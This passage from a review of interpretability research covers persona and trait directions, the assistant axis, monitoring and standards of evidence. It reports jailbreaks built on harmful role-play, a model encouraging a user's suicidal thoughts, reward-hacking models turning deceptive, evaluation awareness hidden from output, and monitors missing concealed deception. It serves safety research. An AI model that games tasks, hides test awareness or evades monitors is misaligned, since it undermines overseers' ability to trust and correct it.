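Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched for web documents related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

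These studies compare models before and after harmful training, so the features could be by-products of that training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a subspace before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing its effects with those of random subspaces of the same size. It concludes that the subspace existed before the fine-tuning and is a cause of the misbehaviour.

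### The assistant axis

A chat model normally presents itself as a helpful AI assistant, but it can also play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the assistant from the rest. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role, and defined the assistant axis as

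v = (average activation as the assistant) − (average over the other roles)

In each model, this direction was similar to the first principal component of the role vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer. Roles therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human or other identity. When told to act as an economist, Qwen said it had been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The jailbreaks in this test asked the model to play a harmful character, and they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering.

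Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler intervention, activation capping, which changes an activation only when its reading along the axis is too low:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length one and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and τ, so the trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving ability may be less favourable on new tests.

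### Emotions and personality traits

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding representations of 171 emotion concepts, such as curiosity and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) explains that these representations follow the emotional tone of a conversation and causally influence what the model writes. The Anthropic researchers call them "functional emotions" but do not claim that Claude feels anything.

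*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* partly supports this comparison with human emotions but raises two objections. Human emotions have variable patterns of brain activity, while Claude's representations are consistent and discrete. Emotions in animals also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's representations only adjust its output. These objections concern the word "emotion" and do not affect the causal finding. However, that finding comes from one model, so it does not show whether other models have the same directions.

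A direction that seems to represent a trait may instead represent the words people use to describe it. To reduce this risk, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, compared opposite reactions to the same situation. They wrote 500 pairs of texts for each of the "Big Five" personality traits and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active mainly on one side. They reworded the texts and checked the features again. The table shows the number of texts, out of 500, on which the chosen feature was active.

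| Trait | Original texts (high / low in the trait) | Reworded texts (high / low in the trait) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 |

Rewording made little difference for three traits but nearly halved the gap for neuroticism, so that feature probably depended partly on particular words.

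Zhang and colleagues also required that steering with a feature change the model's answer to at least one question in the expected way. This is a weak requirement, but they then tested the features on a separate set of situations. They report that steering moved the model's choices in both directions while its answers remained coherent, and that it had both good and bad effects on social tasks. They studied only one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

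Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, may limit what trait vectors can do. *PERSONA* (2026) used the persona-vector method to make a vector for each end of each Big Five trait. Adding the "careless" vector at a strength of 1 raised the model's rating for carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100. But traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, were hard to produce even with strong steering.

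### New features and rotated ones

Model diffing, which compares the internal features of two models, can wrongly suggest that fine-tuning has created a feature. Barez and colleagues explain that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish this rotation from the creation of a new feature.

Suppose a model represents sarcasm along (1, 0) before fine-tuning and along (0.6, 0.8) afterwards, and its later layers adjust to match. A text with sarcasm of strength 5 used to add (5, 0) to the activation and now adds (3, 4), but the model behaves the same. A dictionary trained on both models could have a separate entry for each direction, so the first entry would seem to have disappeared and the second would look new. Someone who kept measuring sarcasm along (1, 0) would get 3 instead of 5 and might conclude that the model had become less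 sarcastic.

One precaution, which Barez and colleagues attribute to Bricken and colleagues, is to train the dictionary in stages. Researchers start with a dictionary for the original model and continue its training on three combinations:

- the original model with the fine-tuning data;
- the fine-tuned model with the original data;
- the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data.

Only entries that appear in the last combination and no other are likely to come from fine-tuning, and Barez and colleagues recommend treating even those as hypotheses. It would also help to compare the texts on which the "old" and "new" entries are active, and the effect of adding each entry in its own model. For the two sarcasm directions, both the texts and the effects would match.

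Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the same dictionary for GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, which cannot produce spurious new entries. Rotation could still distort the dictionary's readings, but their steering results suggest that the distortion was small, because the toxic-persona direction affected behaviour in both the original and the fine-tuned models. They had expected the representations to stay similar because the fine-tuning was brief.

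Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, changes a model much more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made persona vectors from 17 saved versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Since a base model does not reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex who was, for example, evil, and had the model continue the description. They could make working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors for "evil" reached their full effect early, but those for humour barely worked even at the end.

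The earliest vectors steered the finished chat model even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. That is still far higher than expected for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the finished model responded only to the part of an early vector that lies along the final one, the early vector would have about 30% of the effect of a final vector of the same length. Later vectors generally had larger effects, which is consistent with training gradually refining one direction but does not prove it, since quite different vectors can steer a model in similar ways.

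The results were less consistent in a second model, Apertus 8B. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy taken from early in its pretraining mostly worked on the chat version, but "evil" vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

A vector's meaning can also change while its label stays the same. As pretraining continued, the answers used to make the "evil" vector showed more sadism in both OLMo-3 and Apertus. The sycophantic answers became more direct in OLMo-3 but not in Apertus. Because the method makes each vector from the model's own answers, some of these changes may reflect what the model could write rather than how it represented the trait.

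The assistant axis also seems to come partly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the corresponding base models. The base models then completed the phrase "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. The direction therefore had a related but different meaning before post-training.

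### From one model to another

Comparing directions in separately trained models is harder because their coordinates are unrelated. For example, the fifth number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the fifth number in another's, and the models may have different numbers of dimensions. Lu and colleagues therefore compared how the same roles were arranged along each model's principal components. The table shows the correlations.

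| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| First (resemblance to the assistant) | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 |

The main component has almost the same meaning in all three models, but the others increasingly differ, so a less prominent trait may not have an equivalent direction in every model.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made new persona vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The two models gave nearly identical results for 17 traits relevant to therapists and other clinicians. The same six traits, including empathy, were already strong without steering, and the only difference was which one trait the researchers could not steer. Of 19 general traits, steering strengthened 16 in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. Steering may therefore strengthen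 a trait in one model but not in another, even when each vector is made for the model it steers.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tried to carry vectors over directly. They ran a small and a large model on the same texts and fitted a matrix A and an offset p so that

h_large ≈ A h_small + p

To carry over a steering vector v, one applies the map to the small model's activation with and without the vector and takes the difference:

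[A(h + v) + p] − [A h + p] = Av

The offset cancels, so Av is the corresponding vector for the large model. Bello and colleagues moved vectors from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. In one example, a vector for dogs made the larger model continue an unrelated sentence with a story about a dog-catcher. They also found that an approximately linear map related the two models' sparse autoencoder dictionaries, and that it fitted them better than it fitted random matrices.

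These results support the idea that related models share directions, but the two models belong to the same family. The hypothesis applies only to models with the same tokenizer and training data. If only the larger model has learned a concept or ability, the smaller one has no vector for it, so researchers would still need to search for one in the larger model.

### Monitoring

Lu and colleagues tested whether the assistant axis could detect a model drifting out of character during a conversation. Other language models played the users in conversations of up to 15 rounds. All three models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when discussing the user's emotional problems or the model's own nature. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping the activations mitigated this.

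A reply's position along the axis predicted harm only moderately well. The researchers had a model play a role, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful replies. Each rate is an average over 440 questions, so predictions about a single reply would probably be worse. The correlation is limited partly because the axis measures distance from the assistant in any direction. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

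A monitor might also add little information beyond the conversation itself. The content of the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis.

Wang and colleagues' toxic-persona feature may be more valuable because it can change before behaviour does. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still showed no misbehaviour on their 44 test questions. Misbehaviour appeared on those questions when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model showed no misbehaviour on the same questions, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

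However, the researchers chose this feature after seeing which models had become misaligned. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence for such early warnings is similarly retrospective. Wang and colleagues partly addressed the problem by repeating the first step of their search without the test questions. The toxic-persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most, but someone would have had to recognise their importance.

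Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* proposes a kind of psychiatric monitoring for language models, based on Anthropic's experiments with emotion concepts. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI hope to build an early-warning system from such features, but are more cautious about what they have shown so far. They describe their study as a relatively easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could reproduce it without much sampling, and compared models before and after a short period of training on narrow data. They say ordinary post-training, which is longer and more varied, may require other tools.

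## How causal and how stable the seven findings are

A probe, a steering vector and a swap can all yield a direction for the same concept, but each answers a different question about it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify such questions with the causal ladder, a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs:

- Association: does A tend to occur with B?
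- Intervention: does changing A change B?
- Counterfactual: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

### Refusal on the causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result justifies | What it does not justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
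| Intervention | Does changing the activations induce refusal? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For a harmful request that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works for other requests |

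The first two rungs can give very different answers. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, and a model refuses 90% of those and 10% of the others. An early layer detects harm and writes a signal h, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. It also passes the same information to later layers by another route, and those layers ignore h. Then

p(refuse | h = 1) = 0.9, but p(refuse | do(h := 1)) = 0.5

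The "do" means that researchers set h to 1 for every request. A probe on h would predict refusal very well, but setting h leaves the overall refusal rate at 50%.

If adding a direction induces refusal, the direction is sufficient to produce it under the tested conditions. Other directions may also produce refusal, and the model may not normally use this one. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a "control handle". Before calling it the model's own variable for refusal, they would want further evidence, such as an effect that carries over to other data, few side effects, and predictable results when combined with other interventions.

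The general problem is whether a finding is identifiable, meaning that the evidence rules out alternative explanations. This depends on which tests are available. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, different steering vectors can have the same effect on every measured output, so telling them apart would require another test.

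Some counterfactual claims about a network can be tested directly. A researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt, with the same random numbers, and change one activation to see what the network would have done. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is too pessimistic for claims of this kind. It is much harder to find out what would have happened if the model had represented a request as harmful, because the researcher must first know which change to the activation corresponds to that and what should stay the same.

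Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. About half of the claims could be read as causally stronger than the method supported. For example, a paper might say that a component "encodes" a concept after only a patching experiment. The count depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, and some researchers may use these verbs loosely by convention, so it is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of mistakes.

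### Five criteria for a finding

The ladder classifies claims but does not measure how strong the evidence for them is. Barez and colleagues propose five criteria for that:

- Attribution faithfulness: do the importance scores that a method gives to parts of a model match the measured effects of intervening on them?
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for?
- Stability: does the finding survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt?
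- Causal validity: are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- Human interpretability: does the explanation help people predict what the model will do, or fix its errors?

For stability across seeds, researchers run a method K times and compare the results of every pair of runs:

stability = [1 / (K(K − 1))] Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Fᵢ is the set of features from run i, and Align measures the similarity of two sets. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the sum counts each pair twice and comes to 3. Dividing by the six ordered pairs gives a stability of 0.5. The score is uninformative for methods without randomness. For example, a difference in means computed from the same examples never changes, so it would score 1 even if it had nothing to do with the concept. A better test for such a method is to rerun it on new examples.

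Barez and colleagues also measure whether an intervention works equally well on reworded prompts. Their score for one prompt is

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effects) / (average squared effect)

If a steering vector has effects of 0.4 and 0.2 on two wordings, the variance is 0.01 and the average square is 0.1, so the consistency is 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. Effects of 0.3 and −0.3 give a consistency of 0. Effects of −0.3 and −0.3 give 1, so a steering vector that always backfires would get a perfect score. One therefore has to report the direction of the effect as well.

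The tests of causal validity use a performance measure M, such as the share of correct answers. Let S be the part of the model under study:

necessity = 1 − M(without S) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(S alone) / M(whole model)

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|

"Without S" means replacing the activations in S with reference values, and "S alone" means replacing everything else. Suppose a model names the right person in 90% of prompts normally, 36% without S and 27% with S alone. The necessity of S is 1 − 0.36/0.9 = 0.6 and its sufficiency is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3. Removing S lowers performance on this task by 54 percentage points. If it also lowers performance on two unrelated tasks by 6 and 12 points, its specificity is 54/(54 + 6 + 12) = 0.75.

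If a model stores the same information in two places, and either is enough, each place has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. The scores are reversed if the model needs two parts at once. On questions with two options, a model that falls from 90% accuracy to pure guessing has a necessity score of only 0.44, because guessing still gets half the answers right. Specificity also depends on how many other behaviours the researchers test, since each additional one can only lower it.

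The necessity score is an average over prompts, while Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular prompt. Effects on individual prompts can cancel out in the average. If removing S turned 20% of answers from right to wrong and another 20% from wrong to right, the score would be 0, although S affected 40% of answers.

Few explanations do well on every test. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that supposedly produces a behaviour, typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour. They recommend comparing any result with that of a random set of parts of the same size. They also acknowledge that other metrics could be reasonable, that thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five criteria may take too many resources in large studies.

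Besides a random part of a trained model, a network with random weights is a useful control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and testing it against specific alternatives.

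### Why reading and changing need different directions

A concept can have one direction along which the model writes it and another along which later layers read it. Garg and colleagues proved that the two can be almost perpendicular. A small version of their construction has two features in four dimensions:

| | Writing direction | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) | b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) |
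| Feature 2 | a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0) | b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The dot product of b₁ with a₁ is 1 and with a₂ is 0, so reading feature 1 with b₁ is exact, and the presence of feature 2 does not affect it. Yet a₁ and b₁ have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. The writing directions of the two features have a similarity of 0.9.

A perfect probe can be a bad steering vector. Adding b₁, the direction found by the probe, raises the reading of feature 1 by 10 but also raises the reading of feature 2 by 9. Adding a₁ raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged. Using a₁ as a probe for feature 1 is just as bad, because it gives a reading of 9 on a text that contains only feature 2.

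Garg and colleagues showed that this arrangement works for very large numbers of features without using many more dimensions than a conventional one. This is a mathematical possibility, not a measurement of a real model. The arrangement also requires long vectors. If no reading or writing vector is longer than γ and reading is exact, the cosine similarity between a feature's two directions must be at least 1/γ². In the example, every vector has length √10, so the minimum is 0.1. If every vector had length 1, the two directions would have to coincide.

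The same result settles a disagreement about whether the encoder or the decoder direction of a sparse autoencoder entry is the feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues conclude that a feature has both, one for reading and one for writing.

The 2024 paper by Park and colleagues that gives three versions of the linear representation hypothesis also suggests a way to convert a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it. In the last layer, a model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the activation with a vector for that word. To read gender there, one can use g, the difference between two word vectors such as those for "queen" and "king". To change gender without disturbing unrelated concepts, the paper proposes adding C⁻¹g to the activation, where C is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors.

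Suppose the word vectors have two coordinates, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 1, and g is (2, 1). Dividing each coordinate of g by its variance gives the steering vector, (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). An unrelated concept could have the word difference (2, −1). Adding the steering vector changes the reading of that concept by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, whereas adding g would change it by 3. The two gender directions, g and the steering vector, are 37 degrees apart in ordinary geometry, but Park and colleagues define a different inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles, under which they count as the same direction. The conversion assumes that unrelated concepts vary independently across the vocabulary, and it applies most directly to the last layer.

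For earlier layers, everything the model computes afterwards matters. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small addition v into three factors:

effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv lists how much the addition changes each word's logit, r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others, σ is the standard deviation, and corr is the correlation. All three factors weight words by their current probability. Shafran and Geva call them, in order, capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how strongly the output reacts to v, responsiveness is how easily the concept can become more likely in this context, and alignment is how far the change favours words for the concept over other words.

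If the words for a concept have a combined probability P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). It is highest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the concept is nearly impossible or nearly certain. Suppose a model is about to name a colour, with probabilities of 0.2 for green, 0.5 for blue and 0.3 for red, and someone wants it to say "green".

| Effect of the addition on the logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Product |
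|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green rises by 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Blue rises by 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| Every colour rises by 1 | 0 | 0.4 | undefined | 0 |
| Green rises by 1, but its probability is only 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last row shows why the same vector can work in one context and do almost nothing in another. It also shows that the factors are partly linked, because a low probability for green reduces both capacity and responsiveness.

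Shafran and Geva tested this with differences in means for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared cases in the highest and lowest quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. The formula multiplies these factors, so a small effect is expected when one of them is small. The results show that this formula for tiny additions still describes larger ones reasonably well.

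In most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in different contexts had cosine similarities below 0.2. In another context, a direction kept less than 10% of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. This may explain why a steering vector that works on average can backfire on particular inputs.

The effect of adding a direction also depends on where in the text it is added. For the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added a direction for green at different words. The output was most sensitive to changes at the final word, but the direction was poorly aligned there (0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green"). Adding it at "green", seven positions earlier, had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large.

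Capacity also helps explain why probes often steer badly. The output was sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions in the activation space, around 1% of its dimensions. A typical linear probe had only 38% more capacity than a random direction, compared with 90% more for a typical difference in means. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions with the most capacity, accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma). These "causal probes" often did about as well as a difference in means, so they are more useful for explaining why probes steer badly than for improving steering.

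The experiments measured a concept by the probability of words associated with it. This measure works better for topics and colours than for sycophancy, which a model can express in ordinary words.

### The seven findings compared

The first table gives the method, the number of dimensions and the strongest causal test for each finding.

| Finding | Method | Dimensions | Strongest causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
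| Gender | Erasing | One is enough to defeat linear probes; nonlinear traces remain | Erasing it narrows the gender gap of a profession classifier, though much of the gap returns after retraining |
| Truth | Probing | One for affirmative statements, at least two with negation | Adding it makes a model label false statements as true; a direction for likely text has a similar but smaller effect |
| Sycophancy | Adding | One | Adding it makes written replies more sycophantic, but not multiple-choice answers |
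| Names in a sentence | Swapping | One | Swapping it changes about 75% of answers to the predicted name |
| Days of the week | Fitting curves | Two | Moving the activation to another day's place on the circle gives that day's answer |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Learning dictionaries | One per entry | Amplifying it to ten times its highest observed strength makes the model say it is the bridge |
| Character traits | Tracking through training | One per trait | Adding a toxic-persona direction causes misbehaviour, and subtracting it suppresses misbehaviour |

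The second table shows how stable each finding is. A dash means that none of the experiments described in earlier sections tested it.

| Finding | New data | New seeds | Other methods | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Occupations keep similar positions in vectors from other text | – | Removing the difference in means once works about as well on linear probes as 35 rounds of INLP | Readable in word vectors and in BERT |
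| Truth | Transfers to new topics, but often fails on negated statements | CCS can find different properties | Similar accuracy, very different effects | Similar two-dimensional structure in three models |
| Sycophancy | Similar vectors backfire on about a third of inputs | Not random, but 200 or more examples give a nearly fixed vector | Different prompts give quite different vectors | Behaviours that are easy to steer in one model tend to be easy in another |
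| Names in a sentence | Works with new names and templates | – | Similar to a direction calculated from the attention heads that use it | Linear maps also fit Pythia models that have learned the task |
| Days of the week | Surrounding text mostly shifts the circle and sometimes resizes it | – | Planes from a probe and an autoencoder both work, but not equally well in every layer | Circles in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama |
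| Golden Gate Bridge | Responds to several languages and to photographs | –; in a smaller model, two dictionaries shared 42% of entries | – | Similar experiments in Llama 3.1 depended on layer, strength and context |
| Character traits | Rewording changes the results for some traits | – | The assistant axis resembles the first principal component | The assistant axis is similar in three models, but lesser components are not |

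Some entries for sycophancy and character traits describe a group of behaviours rather than one direction, so they are weaker evidence about any single concept.

The experiments on names and days have the best causal tests, because the researchers predicted a particular answer in advance. The tests for sycophancy and the bridge measured only whether a behaviour became more common, which many interventions might achieve by accident or just because they are strong. The gender experiment tested the model itself least directly, because it changed the decisions of a separate classifier, not BERT's own predictions.

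Even the tests on names and days do not establish a full mechanism. The weekday experiment is close to a test of sufficiency, since it averaged out the rest of the activation, but it did not show how the model calculates the answer. In the names test, the direction in the residual stream passed checks that showed a direction in an MLP to be misleading, but a success rate of 75% leaves a quarter of answers unexplained.

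The number of dimensions found for a concept depends partly on the method. A difference in means always gives one direction, even if the concept occupies a plane or a curve. Finding one dimension is therefore informative only if researchers allowed more and found that they added little. Truth, for example, looked one-dimensional until researchers included negated statements. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a common error, in which probes trained on different data recover different directions from the same larger subspace and each looks like the concept's only direction.

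The column for seeds has the most gaps. These matter little for a difference in means, but more for methods with random starting values, such as distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders. No entry in the table concerns the seed of the language model itself. Retraining a large model several times would be very expensive, but without it nobody can tell whether training reliably produces a direction or whether the direction is an accident of one run. Comparing model families is an imperfect substitute, since the families also differ in data and design.

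The findings also differ in what a failure on new data would imply. If a truth probe fails on negated statements, it was probably detecting something other than truth. If a steering vector backfires on a third of inputs, the direction may still be relevant but badly aligned in those contexts, as Shafran and Geva's results suggest. Testing the vector at other positions and measuring its effect on the logits could help show whether this is the case.

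### Is practical success enough?

Researchers disagree about whether such gaps matter if a method works. In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for what it called pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and chooses those where it can contribute most. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes judging this work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

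Nanda and colleagues believe that the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising than the old one. Their opening example is Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Steering only has to make the model behave as it would outside a test, so researchers don't need to know every way the model represents being tested.

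Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the real goal. In the evaluation awareness example, a vector might stop the model from mentioning tests without stopping it from recognising them. A proxy based on counting mentions would show success whether or not the model still recognised tests. Joshi and colleagues also cite probes on sparse autoencoder entries, which did well on data like their training data and worse on other data. They think the training data had not narrowed down which features would generalise.

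The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the understanding Joshi and colleagues require depends on the purpose. To classify texts, they say, it is enough to identify a representation up to changes that keep the two classes linearly separable. Steering may require only the right subspace, even if the individual directions in it remain uncertain. Editing a particular fact requires identifying the individual elements. A pragmatist could accept all this and choose proxy tasks that suit each purpose.

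The theoretical guarantees also have limits. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that provably recovers concepts from pairs of texts if the concepts vary enough between the pairs. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the autoencoder cannot separate them. Researchers therefore have to check how their concepts vary, just as they would have to check that a proxy task resembles the real one. Because the condition is stated, they know what to check and what kind of failure to expect.

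Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have done harmful things, such as attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" when they did.

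The change also reflects which methods have worked. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text is proving tractable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. In a separate test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it.

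The method has the same weakness as other autoencoders. Training rewards a description only for allowing a good reconstruction, so nothing directly requires it to describe the activation faithfully. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Such checks are reasonable for an auditor, who can investigate each description as a lead. They are less useful for a monitor that has to judge millions of activations automatically, and Lindsey's team does not yet consider tools of this kind reliable enough to be a primary defence.

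Some researchers think the ambitious programme was abandoned too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argues that the best-known evidence for superposition was misread. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, which Cammarata attributes to poor architecture and weak tools. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

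Two studies from November 2026 extend the case to language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also at Goodfire, report that MLP neurons are sparse, can be described briefly, and activate predictably. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two inputs with little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but adds the name "John" for both.

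If neurons are good units, one source of instability disappears, because a model's neurons are fixed, whereas a dictionary depends on the seed, size and training data of a second network. But knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain how a model produces a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. Cammarata presents the argument for neurons as a working hypothesis. It concerns MLP neurons, so researchers would still need to find directions in the residual stream.

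How much understanding is enough also depends on whether people would notice mistakes. If a filter for harmful requests stops working, people who check a sample of its decisions can notice that its error rate has risen. But when developers use a tool to rule out a hidden tendency to deceive, a mistake is harder to notice. The tool can find every tendency planted in a set of test models and still miss one that works in an unfamiliar way, and no practical failure would reveal the mistake until the model acted on that tendency.
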